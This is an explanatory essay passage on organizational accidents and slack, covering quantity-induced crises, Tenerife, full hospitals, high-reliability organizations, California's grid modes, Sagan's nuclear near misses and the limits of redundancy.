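Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, a collapse in Rudolph and Repenning's model involves only familiar interruptions, each with a known remedy. They concluded that the sheer number of ordinary events can cause a disaster, and called this a quantity-induced crisis to distinguish it from a crisis that starts with something new. They accepted that many real crises combine the two.

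One of their examples is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had seven minutes to decide how to respond to an unidentified aircraft. They were also fighting gunboats while their ship's forward gun was jammed, and listening through headphones that sometimes carried a different message in each ear. Overload plausibly contributed, but Rudolph and Repenning inferred it from published accounts. Nobody measured the crew's backlog, so nobody knows whether it passed a tipping point.

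The upside-down U is the most doubtful part of the model. It comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which two psychologists derived in 1908 by giving electric shocks to mice in a maze. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge that critics doubt the result holds in other settings, but reply that studies of people working under severe time pressure tend to support it, more strongly when performance means the rate of correct responses. Evidence about groups is less favourable. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998), in *Human Factors*, report research in which well-functioning groups kept improving as stress increased. This does not rule out a tipping point, since any group must have a limit, but it means that the model cannot be used to locate that limit. The model also assumes that people discover their errors at once, and errors discovered later would probably make matters worse.

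If the model is right, some common advice for emergencies can be harmful. Researchers who study novel failures often recommend stepping back and questioning one's assumptions. While people do that, they resolve fewer interruptions, and near the tipping point the pause may cause the collapse. The crew at Three Mile Island badly needed to question their first explanation, but Rudolph and Repenning argue that in an overload of routine problems it may be better to follow a rule that people worked out earlier, when they had time to think. For example, climbing teams on Everest often set a time at which everyone must turn back, wherever they are, because lack of oxygen will impair their judgement near the summit.

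Another remedy is to give up some of the work. On the aircraft carrier, sending one aircraft away cost the navy at least $38 million, the price of the aircraft, but the others landed safely. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the decision may have prevented a worse accident by reducing the load on an overwhelmed crew.

People can't reliably learn from experience where the threshold lies. Below it, a little more effort has always been enough, so people become more confident as the danger grows. In the model, a possible warning sign is a backlog that keeps growing while the rate of completed work, after an initial rise, starts to fall. Rudolph and Repenning presented this sign as an idea for others to test.

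### How coupling tightened at Tenerife

Perrow accepted that a system's coupling could change over the years, but Weick thought it could change much faster. In *Loose Coupling*, Weick (1988) traced his work on the subject to a 1974 paper in which he criticized systems theorists for treating interdependence as a constant when it is a variable. He later applied the idea to the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, on 27 March 1977. Rudolph and Repenning used his analysis as the starting point for their model.

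The KLM and Pan Am aircraft were both flying to Las Palmas when a bomb closed the airport there. According to McCreary and colleagues, KLM landed at Tenerife first and let its passengers off. Pan Am landed 45 minutes later and kept its passengers on board. Las Palmas reopened 15 minutes after that, and Pan Am was ready to leave but was parked behind the KLM aircraft and could not get past. More than two hours passed before KLM had refuelled, collected its passengers and prepared to leave.

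Slack disappeared in several ways during the wait. The KLM crew were approaching a strict limit on their working hours and wanted to get back to Amsterdam that evening. Cloud and fog cut visibility to as little as 300 metres, so the controllers could not see the aircraft and everyone depended on the radio. The cockpit recorder captured the KLM captain urging his crew to hurry before the weather closed in again, according to an Air Line Pilots Association investigation reported in Flight Safety Foundation (1993). The tower sent both aircraft down the same runway, KLM to turn round at the far end and Pan Am to leave it at a side exit.

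The tower then gave KLM its route after take-off, which was not permission to take off. While the first officer was still reading the route back, the captain released the brakes and the aircraft began to roll. The first officer ended with an unclear phrase that the controller took to mean KLM was in position and waiting. The controller told KLM to stand by. At the same moment Pan Am radioed that it was still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered, causing a squeal in the KLM cockpit. The KLM flight engineer asked whether Pan Am was clear of the runway, and the captain answered firmly that it was. The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later, and 583 people died.

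When the two aircraft first landed, neither crew's actions much affected the other. By the end, Pan Am could leave only after KLM, both were using one runway, and a single radio channel carried every warning. Two ordinary messages that overlapped for a few seconds could now contribute to a disaster. In Perrow's terms, the steps could no longer be delayed or reordered, and nothing could replace the radio.

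Psych Safety's *The Vulnerable System*, a summary of Weick's article, points out that Weick reconstructed the crew's thinking from transcripts and reports after the event, so he argued for these mechanisms without measuring them. Other explanations also fit. Weick himself stressed the captain's seniority, which made it hard for the others to challenge him. The captain had also spent more than ten years as an instructor, and in simulator training the instructor plays the controller and gives permission to take off. Although the crew had reasons to hurry, they could still have waited a few more seconds to ask about Pan Am, so they left some slack unused.

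### Full hospitals

The operators at Three Mile Island feared that the pressurizer would "go solid", meaning that it would fill with water, which hardly compresses, and lose its buffer of easily compressed steam. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) uses the phrase for a hospital in which every bed is full.

A hospital is usually loosely coupled. Each unit has its own staff, and if intensive care is full, new patients can stay for a while in the emergency or recovery room. Cook and Rasmussen describe what happened at a large American hospital when those spaces also filled up. Near the end of a routine operation, the recovery room staff refused to take the patient because they had no free bed. One of their beds held a second patient, who was waiting for a bed in intensive care. A third patient, in intensive care, was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but a fourth patient was still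 in the ward bed. He was ready to go home, but the relative collecting him was late, and this delay held up the operating theatre. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.

The staff responded sensibly to the shortage, but some of their responses made it worse. Because beds usually became free in time, surgeons and anaesthetists got used to starting operations before they had a bed for the patient afterwards. Once, they had to cancel an operation when the patient was already under anaesthetic, because someone in intensive care had deteriorated and could not move out. Staff also hid their unit's remaining slack. A nurse might say that cleaners were still working on an empty bed, or a doctor might keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the place for a planned operation. Each tactic helped one unit but kept the rest of the hospital full.

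Cook and Rasmussen argue that a full hospital makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee or recover from, not that it causes them directly. Their evidence consists of cases and a conceptual model, and they say there was little other research on the subject. The cases do show that a system can become tightly coupled just by filling up, without any change to its equipment or layout.

### Why organizations use up their slack

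Running a hospital full can also pay well, because it spreads fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen quote the "law of stretched systems", which they attribute to Hirschhorn: "every system always operates at its capacity". According to this law, people soon use any improvement or new technology to get more out of the system rather than keeping it as slack. The law is a rule of thumb with no stated exceptions, so a system that kept spare capacity for years would contradict it.

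Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered an explanation of why this tends to happen. He pictured an organization's work as a point moving inside three boundaries, which mark financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push the point away from financial failure by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move it toward the limit of safe operation. People try small changes all the time, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last.

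Safeguards can hide this movement. A person who skips one of several layers of protection usually sees no bad result because the others still work. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which no one person can see. Rasmussen's example was the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking had each reduced the safety margin. He argued that without the final error, something else would probably have set off the accident later.

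Cook and Rasmussen added that people's idea of the safe limit moves. Organizations normally keep a margin between their operations and the point where they expect accidents, but only an accident shows clearly where the real limit is. When they cross that margin and nothing happens, they come to regard the new position as normal.

The checking team faces the same incentives. If it goes from 8 items an hour to 9.5, the extra output appears in the figures every day, but the 30 extra hours of recovery appear only after a surge, so a manager who adds the work may see only benefits for months.

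Rasmussen's account is hard to test because an investigator who knows that an accident happened can usually find a history of cut corners. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation of his model that reproduces the drift. The simulation makes his reasoning more credible, but it does not show how often real organizations drift or how many stop in time.

### The case for less slack

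Lean production, which Toyota developed in its car factories, treats large stocks and idle capacity as waste. Its supporters also argue that stock hides problems. If there is a pile of parts between two machines, the second keeps running when the first breaks down, and nobody hurries to find the cause. With little stock, everyone notices the breakdown at once and has a reason to fix its cause. Bainbridge similarly argued that automatic controls can hide problems.

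The queue arithmetic partly supports this view, because much of the everyday waiting comes from irregularity. If every check took exactly six minutes, the average wait before a check at 9.5 items an hour would fall from 1 hour 54 minutes to 57 minutes, even with random arrivals. Rudolph and Repenning's simulations also support this view, since organizations with steadier workloads survived longer on average. But steadier work does not replace spare capacity. With only half an item an hour to spare, the team would still need 40 hours to clear a surge of 20 items.

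Rasmussen also had doubts about large safety margins, although he had described how organizations wear them away. He expected people to adapt to a wider margin by using it up, and gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He thought that working close to a visible limit may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that wears away unpredictably under pressure. He therefore recommended making the limits visible and letting people practise near them. That advice works only where people can find the limit before an accident happens, and he and Cook later wrote that its exact position is uncertain in practice.

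Workers in lean production can stop the line, an advantage that many hazardous systems lack. Stopping gives them time to find a fault, which stock would otherwise have provided. A hospital cannot stop, because patients keep arriving and their conditions keep changing. When beds were short, staff hid the ones they had and managers ended up knowing less about how much room was left, contrary to the lean production idea that shortages bring problems into the open.

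## How do high-reliability organizations keep room to recover?

Many organizations gradually use up their slack, but some that run hazardous operations at a fast pace go for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how these high-reliability organizations do it. The group's founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had moved into technology and policy, and Karlene Roberts, an organizational psychologist. Paul Schulman, a political scientist at Mills College, joined them. In 1990 Roberts proposed a rough test based on how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but didn't. If the number is in the tens of thousands, the organization qualifies as highly reliable.

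The researchers mainly watched people and asked them questions. They studied air traffic control, the power grid run by the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. From autumn 1989 they also spent six months observing the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant at all hours. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports on two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, which the researchers followed through training and across the Pacific under four captains. Carrier crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck, refuel them with their engines running and handle live bombs close by. Many crew members are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

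The group chose these organizations because they seemed to succeed, and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. *Organizing for Reliability* (2018), a later book on the research, adds that the team studied parts of larger organizations, which may not be typical of the whole. It gives the example of aircraft carriers, where the team studied flight operations but the crew also have to navigate, store weapons and feed six thousand people. The studies are therefore better evidence of what people in these places did than of which practices prevented accidents. Critics also dispute whether the organizations were tightly coupled at all.

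### Spare equipment and spare people

An aircraft carrier has duplicates of essential equipment such as computers and radar antennas, and as many spare aircraft and parts as it can hold. But spare aircraft take up deck space that the crew need for moving the others. Deck handlers plan these moves on a scale model. When one of the researchers tried it, the model deck ended up so tightly packed that the only way to free it would have been to push an aircraft into the sea. Rochlin and colleagues noted that carrying fewer aircraft and parts would make moving them much less dangerous but leave the ship less able to fight.

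The navy cannot simply add people either, because berths are scarce. One alternative is what Rochlin and colleagues call "stressing the survivor". Each unit normally works below capacity, so that if one fails, the others can take over its tasks. The cost of this is easy to estimate. If n equal units share the work and one fails, each of the others has to do n / (n − 1) times as much as before. To keep their load at or below a fraction L of capacity, the normal load u must satisfy:

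u ≤ L × (n − 1) / n

With L = 1, two units can normally run at up to 50 percent of capacity and four units at up to 75 percent, but at those limits the remaining units would have no spare capacity to clear a backlog. Keeping the remaining units at 80 percent lowers the limits to 40 percent for two units and 60 percent for four.

The navy relies more on reserves, people with other main jobs who can step in. The Combat Direction Center, from which officers direct the ship in battle, has no duplicate on board, but each of its tasks has a backup somewhere on the carrier or its escort ships. Reserves need less space than duplicate units but more training. Most officers could do several jobs in an emergency because the navy moves them to a new job as soon as they have learned the old one, a practice that looks wasteful.

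This kind of slack depends on time spent practising. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training before deployment had been cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish their training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean. They succeeded, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is only an observer's impression of one ship, but it is the closest the article comes to a comparison.

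Organizations can also borrow slack from another part of the system. Marczyk, Saurin and colleagues (2023), in *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, studied a large private hospital in Brazil during the Covid-19 pandemic. The hospital suspended elective surgery, which emptied a surgical ward. It moved its bone marrow transplant patients there and used their 22-bed ward for intensive care. At the highest peak, a year later, it added another 30 intensive care beds in the surgical recovery room. Several signs suggested that the borrowed rooms had worse infrastructure than the units designed for intensive care.

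### Overlapping jobs and mutual checking

An aircraft landing on a carrier hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and machines below deck, called arresting-gear engines, bring it to a stop. The crew must set four of these engines for each incoming aircraft's weight and speed. Setting them for a heavier aircraft can tear off the incoming plane's hook, and setting them for a lighter one can let the plane roll off the end of the deck.

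Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand. The settings are repeated in two other places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the same channel. Rochlin and colleagues at first found this chatter incoherent, but came to see that experienced people were listening for anything that didn't match the normal routine, rather than really following the conversation. When they heard a mismatch, they reacted almost at once. Because they knew one another's jobs, they could recognize a wrong setting even when someone else was responsible for it.

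By April 1987, the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, involving about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. The Enterprise's record is impressive, but it doesn't establish a precise loss rate. If every landing were an independent trial, no such losses in 250,000 landings would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one in 83,000.

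These checks give people time to recover because they can catch an error while the aircraft is still approaching and the landing signal officer can wave it off. The people checking also sit in different places and have different jobs, so they are less likely than a control-room crew to share a mistaken view. Even so, a wrong order from the tower would reach all four engine teams at once, so the navy has further independent checks there.

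More checking is not always better, because extra people and procedures, like extra safety devices, can interact in ways nobody intended. Marczyk and colleagues point out that workers may also trust them too much and become less careful.

### Discretion and conceptual slack

In *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993), Schulman distinguished spare resources from two less visible kinds of slack. One is control slack, meaning that individuals have some freedom to act without waiting for orders or following a fixed plan.

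Even the lowest-ranking person on an aircraft carrier's flight deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger, despite the navy's steep hierarchy. Superiors may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish anyone for being wrong. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm (1995) described a seaman on the Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the airborne aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day the seaman's superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck.

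This freedom to stop without waiting for approval shortens the required time, but it depends on having a safe way to stop. A halt gives people on the deck more time, but aircraft in the air keep burning fuel, so they need a tanker or an airfield within reach.

Schulman's other kind, conceptual slack, means that people in an organization hold different theories about how its technology works and what might go wrong. At Diablo Canyon, operators, engineers and maintenance staff each analysed the plant in their own way, and a department generally could not settle an important question without persuading the others. The plant had more than 4,000 written procedures, but staff kept revising them and reminded one another that they had neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) later made this idea part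 of its own account of reliability.

Conceptual slack may help people understand a failure faster when the obvious explanation is wrong, but it doesn't make a tank of cooling water last longer. The crew at Three Mile Island kept returning to one explanation for more than two hours, and a colleague with a rival explanation might have shortened that. But disagreement also takes time, which people overloaded with routine problems may not have. It therefore seems best to do most of the arguing before an emergency, when people review procedures and plan maintenance, so that they already know the alternative explanations when they need them.

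### Time as a form of slack

Civil air traffic controllers stay much further from the limits than carrier crews do. Rochlin and colleagues give the example of a rule that keeps aircraft at least five miles apart. How much time that distance provides depends on how fast the aircraft are approaching each other:

time until they meet = separation / closing speed

Suppose two aircraft are five nautical miles apart. If one is catching up with the other at 60 knots (60 nautical miles an hour), the gap closes in five minutes. If they are flying straight at each other at 450 knots each, the closing speed is 900 knots and the gap closes in 20 seconds. In that time a controller would have to notice the danger, choose an instruction and transmit it, and the pilots would have to understand it and turn.

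To preserve the five miles, a controller has to act before the gap shrinks that far. If it takes two minutes to spot the conflict, give instructions and complete the turn, the controller must start when the aircraft are 7 miles apart in the overtaking case, but 35 miles apart in the head-on case. The same buffer of distance can therefore provide very different amounts of time. Controllers also normally assign different altitudes to aircraft flying in opposite directions, which removes most head-on conflicts without relying on anyone to react quickly.

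Unscheduled time in the working day is also a form of slack. In *In Praise of Slack* (2001), M. B. Lawson argued that organizations need more of it as their work becomes more complex, because people use it to pay attention, think and learn from events. *Time for change in implementation research and practice* (2026) applies a similar argument to health care, where people who introduce new practices tend to picture a system that runs at full capacity once the change has settled in, and rarely plan for a reserve. The slack needed for new work often has to come from staff time, so a change meant to improve safety can leave less time for emergencies.

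*A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems* (Saurin and Werle, 2017) proposed an eleven-step method for classifying such different resources together. The method also ranks the sources of disturbance in a system by how well the existing slack covers them. According to Marczyk and colleagues, it classifies each resource by whether it is there by design or only happens to be useful, whether the law requires it, how visible it is and how long it lasts.

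An emergency generator is slack by design. Brazilian rules require a hospital's emergency supply to restart ventilators within 15 seconds of a power failure and to last at least 24 hours. By contrast, the two pumps that kept coolant moving at Three Mile Island were useful only by chance. Managers who are cutting costs are unlikely to sell the generator, but they may remove something whose value in an emergency nobody has recognized.

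Whether an organization keeps its slack also depends on the form the slack takes. *Making room for slack*, a proposal for a conference session that was to include Saurin, argues that people tend to see a fixed stock of extra resources as waste and put the stock to other uses. A system for borrowing resources when needed costs more to design but less to run. Its weakness is that every unit may need help at once, as happened in the full hospital that Cook and Rasmussen described.

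### Who should be in charge?

Perrow saw no clear way to combine the central control that tight coupling calls for with the local control that complexity calls for. He doubted that the same people could be trained both to obey immediately and to investigate and improvise.

La Porte and Paula Consolini replied in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that the organizations they studied switched between forms of control as the pace of work changed.

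In routine periods, people followed standard procedures and the formal hierarchy. When the tempo rose, authority moved to whoever had the most relevant skill, whatever their rank. At an air traffic control centre, for example, colleagues would gather round a controller with heavy traffic to watch for conflicts and offer suggestions, and supervisors would help instead of giving orders. For certain emergencies, everyone had also rehearsed a set of responses, with each person's part assigned in advance. When the pressure eased, the ordinary hierarchy returned.

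Rochlin and colleagues saw the same flexibility on the carriers. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another in person and by telephone, and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree. Each officer resisted demands that would endanger his own unit while pressing others for support. One senior officer described the different arrangements as "overlays" that people placed on the formal organization at different times. Weick had suggested in 1987 that an organization can let its members decide for themselves, and still expect their decisions to fit together, if it first trains them to share the same assumptions and priorities.

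This is a good answer to the claim that central and local control cannot coexist. Under the flight deck rule, senior officers decide in advance that anyone may stop operations, and the person on the spot decides when. This approach is less convincing as an answer to Perrow's concern about unforeseen failures. A rehearsed response covers only emergencies that somebody has imagined, and shifting authority to the expert helps only if people can tell who the expert is. The engineer whose warning never reached Three Mile Island, for example, worked for the reactor's manufacturer rather than the plant.

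### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001): preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. The book became popular with managers, especially in health care.

Preoccupation with failure means treating small faults and near misses as possible signs of something worse. *High-Reliability Health Care* explains that workers look for small problems and report them while they are still easy to fix. Sensitivity to operations means closely watching what happens at the front line. Both principles help people notice failures early, which leaves them more of the available time to respond. Deference to expertise also saves time, since decisions do not have to travel up the hierarchy and back.

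Reluctance to simplify may slow people down at first, because they have to consider several explanations, but it can save much more time if the first explanation is wrong. Commitment to resilience means preparing to contain errors and recover from them. Of the five principles, it is the most clearly connected to available time, because the preparation can include holding reserves or finding a safe temporary state. The others mainly help people use the time the system's design already allows.

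Weick and his colleagues derived the principles largely from existing case studies. The principles are useful descriptions of good practice, but an organization cannot use them to determine how much attention or spare capacity is enough.

### Running out of options on California's grid

Emery Roe and Schulman looked more closely at how the room to recover changes from hour to hour. They began observing the control room of the California Independent System Operator in 2001, during a severe electricity shortage, and published their main account in *High Reliability Management* (2008). When California reorganized its electricity industry in the 1990s, the big utilities sold many of their power stations. From 1998 the system operator, a new body, ran most of the state's transmission grid without owning the stations that supplied it.

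Grid operators must keep supply and demand balanced from moment to moment. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls. If it falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects generators and lines to protect them, and this can spread a blackout.

Roe and Schulman found that the way the operators worked depended on volatility and options. Volatility is how quickly and unpredictably the balance between supply and demand is disturbed. Options are the resources and strategies available for restoring that balance, such as reserve generators, imported power or another route for the current. Each can be high or low, which gives four modes of operation.

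| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **High volatility** | Just in time: operators assemble a solution shortly before they need it | Just for now: operators use whatever will keep the grid going for the moment |
| **Low volatility** | Just in case: large reserves cover most problems | Just this way: operators impose one course of action on everyone |

On a mild day with plenty of spare generation, operators work in "just-in-case" mode, and the main danger is that they stop paying attention. If a heatwave raises demand and a power station fails, they may move to "just-in-time" mode. They still have several ways to meet demand, so they can lose one and use another, but they must follow many changing quantities and may misjudge them.

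As the options run out, the operators move into "just-for-now" mode, which Roe and Schulman considered the most dangerous. A quick repair can use up a resource needed for the next problem, so each solution leaves less room for another. In Perrow's terms, the system has moved from having many routes to the same result towards having only one. Its coupling can tighten in this way within an afternoon, without any change to its equipment.

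To escape this situation, operators reduce the volatility by command. They declare an emergency and, if necessary, order utilities to cut off groups of customers in rotation. In this just-this-way mode, operators still have few options, but demand is under control, provided that everyone complies. California's operator ordered such blackouts on several days in 2001.

During the crisis, the operator declared its most serious stage of emergency when reserves fell below about 1.5 percent of demand. If demand was 30,000 megawatts, that threshold would be 450 megawatts. A single reactor at Diablo Canyon produced about 1,100 megawatts, so suddenly losing one could have exceeded the reserve. The operators cut off some customers before such a loss could occur, accepting a limited loss of service while they could still choose who would bear it and for how long.

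Roe and Schulman based their four modes mainly on observations and interviews in one control room, and counting options requires judgement. Their account nevertheless explains how the same operators with the same equipment could recover easily in the morning and have almost no room for error by the evening, which a fixed classification of systems cannot explain. Roe and Schulman argued that reliability depended on how well the operators could move between modes, and that people who redesigned the grid or its markets for efficiency could unknowingly remove the options those moves relied on.

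## Does tight coupling make accidents unavoidable?

Good practice can keep a hazardous operation running safely for a long time, but Perrow claims that in a complex, tightly coupled system, good practice will eventually fail. For years he mostly studied accidents, while the Berkeley group studied organizations that had avoided them, so the two sides drew on different evidence. In 1993 Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied both sets of ideas to the same case.

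### Nuclear weapons as a test

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* examined how the US military handled its nuclear weapons and warning systems during the Cold War. No weapon had detonated by accident, and the people in charge were strictly disciplined and had strong reason to be careful. Sammarco, a mine-safety engineer who reviewed the evidence for Perrow's theory in a 2003 dissertation, notes that Sagan considered this a tough test for the theory and came to support the theory, contrary to his initial beliefs.

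Sagan had no catastrophe to explain, so he looked for near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots were already heading for the runway when an officer drove out, flashing his lights, to stop them.

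A few days later, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real launch.

Sagan also found that the military often learned little from such events. People who had made mistakes had reasons to hide them, and secrecy kept reports from others who could have used them.

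The same near misses can support either side, however. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observed that Sagan's cases could show either how lucky the military had been or how well its defences worked. At Volk Field, for example, somebody did stop the aircraft. The absence of accidental detonations doesn't settle the question either. If the yearly chance of one were constant and each year independent, 60 years without one would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly chance of almost 5 percent.

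### La Porte's reply and Perrow's response

La Porte replied to Sagan in the 1994 article *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that his group had never proposed a theory that good organization prevents accidents. He said they had described how a few organizations achieved unusually good records, without claiming that those organizations would never fail or that others could become safe by copying them. In his view, Sagan had turned these descriptions into a rival theory that nobody held. La Porte thought the two lines of research complemented each other.

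If that is what the group claimed, its findings do not contradict Perrow's theory, but an organization cannot cite them as proof that it can avoid a normal accident.

Perrow welcomed Sagan's book in the same journal and used it to extend his theory. He separated the claim that some systems will have accidents however hard people try from the claim that people often don't try very hard, because managers and owners have other interests. He also listed conditions that make a serious effort more likely, including long operating experience, good information about errors, and powerful people who are exposed to the danger. Air travel meets these conditions fairly well, partly because executives and politicians fly too.

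Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that adding interest groups and power replaces the theory instead of expanding it. A manager who puts off repairs to save money can cause an accident in a simple, loosely coupled system too, so an explanation based on interests and power does not depend on complexity or coupling.

### When a backup causes the accident

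The Berkeley group had found a lot of redundancy (duplicate equipment or people that can take over if the first fails) on aircraft carriers and regarded it as a source of reliability. Sagan's most influential argument was that redundancy could also cause accidents.

His main example was a B-52 bomber that the US Air Force kept flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup against false alarms. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked or only its communications had failed. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, the crew bailed out, and the bomber crashed on the ice about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, headquarters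 would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, just as it would in a Soviet attack.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give a civilian example. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted.

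In a 2004 article, Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. Extra parts can interact with the rest of the system or fail together, people may neglect a task because they expect somebody else to do it, and people who feel protected may take greater risks. Leveson and colleagues cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example of the third. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed, but the failure of the first caused the second to fail too.

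A simple calculation shows when another backup stops helping. Suppose a plant needs a safety device once a year, and the device fails on that occasion with probability p. A share β of these failures has a cause that would disable every copy at once. Each copy also has a probability q of starting an accident itself during the year. With n copies, the yearly chance of an accident is approximately:

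P(accident) ≈ nq + βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The table gives the number of accidents in 100,000 plant-years, using illustrative values of p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and q = 0.0002.

| Copies of the device | If copies fail independently and start no accidents | With shared failures | With shared failures and accidents the copies start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 10 | 108 | 148 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 160 |
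| 4 | 0.001 | 100 | 180 |

A second copy removes most of the risk, even allowing for shared failures, but a third makes the plant slightly more dangerous. An engineer who assumed that the copies fail independently would think the third had made the plant a hundred times safer. Sagan's examples therefore show that redundancy has a limit, which depends on β and q. The navy keeps β low by having people with different jobs, in different parts of the ship, check the arresting gear.

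### Decoupling as an alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues agree with Perrow about the limits of redundancy but disagree with his conclusion, because they think redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or fit interlocks that block an unsafe action. Plugs that fit only the correct socket prevent wiring errors without adding another component to monitor. Many of these measures simplify a system, so they avoid Perrow's objection that safety devices add complexity.

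Dulac and colleagues also question the idea that designers can protect only against accidents they foresee. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every possible cause of sinking. This seems a strong reply to Perrow's argument about unforeseen combinations of failures. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, although nobody had planned for that morning's events. But lifeboats help only if passengers have time to board them, so some protection against unforeseen failures still depends on how much time is available.

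Perrow also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to loosen their coupling, so he was not quite as one-sided as this criticism suggests. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that his analysis points towards this remedy, but are more optimistic that a simpler, less tightly coupled design can usually achieve the same basic goals, though often less efficiently.

Dulac and colleagues think air traffic control shows that a loosely coupled design can work. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the contact between them to controlled handovers, and reserved some areas for particular kinds of flight. These measures and the wide spacing between aircraft give controllers time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers can usually delay or divert flights, at least in peacetime, when the Berkeley researchers observed them. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety records of these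 organizations support Perrow's theory, because the organizations' operations are relatively simple and loosely coupled.

Perrow had made a similar point about air traffic control, but carriers are harder to classify. An aircraft low on fuel cannot wait, and its landing must follow a fixed sequence, but the ship as a whole often has other options. People disagree about whether carriers refute Perrow partly because they are describing different systems.

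Decoupling also explains why some practices of high-reliability organizations may not work elsewhere. On a carrier, a junior sailor can safely abort a landing because there is usually little other traffic nearby. Leveson and colleagues compare this with a busy airport, where pilots who broke off landings to reduce one danger have increased another that they could not see, by coming dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

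Leveson and colleagues also argue that many engineers lack the knowledge La Porte and Consolini described, who wrote that people in the organizations they studied knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. Foam broke away from the space shuttle's fuel tank for two decades without NASA fully understanding why, and Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed flights to go ahead despite unresolved problems.

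Dulac and colleagues also criticize Roberts's test, which counts how often an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not. For many dangerous activities, one can imagine a failure at any of the 86,400 seconds in a day, so an organization could have a disaster every day and still pass a threshold of tens of thousands of such non-failures. A proper comparison needs accident rates for similar activities over the same operating time. By that standard, they say, landing on an aircraft carrier has a relatively high accident rate.

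### Vague terms and disputed examples

Hopkins criticizes the theory more directly. He argues that its terms are poorly defined, that it covers only a very small category of accidents, and that some important parts of it appear to be wrong.

The vagueness makes the theory hard to test. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred the complexity and coupling of the systems on his chart partly from how often they had accidents. If so, their accident records are not independent evidence for the theory. He proposed testing it with more rigorous definitions on systems he had not included.

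Leveson and colleagues argue that the chart also does not match actual accident rates. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell but have a very low accident rate, while mining is fairly low on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. They add that oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, although Perrow put manufacturing in the safest cell. This last example is unfair, because *Accidents, Normal* lists chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Mining is also a weak counterexample if most deaths there come from component failure accidents, which the theory is not meant to explain.

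A stronger objection is that Perrow grouped whole industries together, though designs within an industry can differ greatly. His own comparison of steam generators shows that nuclear reactors do not all have the same coupling. Leveson and colleagues also note that his chart leaves out the hazard. A bakery can have complicated processes and still be less dangerous than a plant that makes toxic chemicals, so two systems with equal complexity and coupling may have very different accidents.

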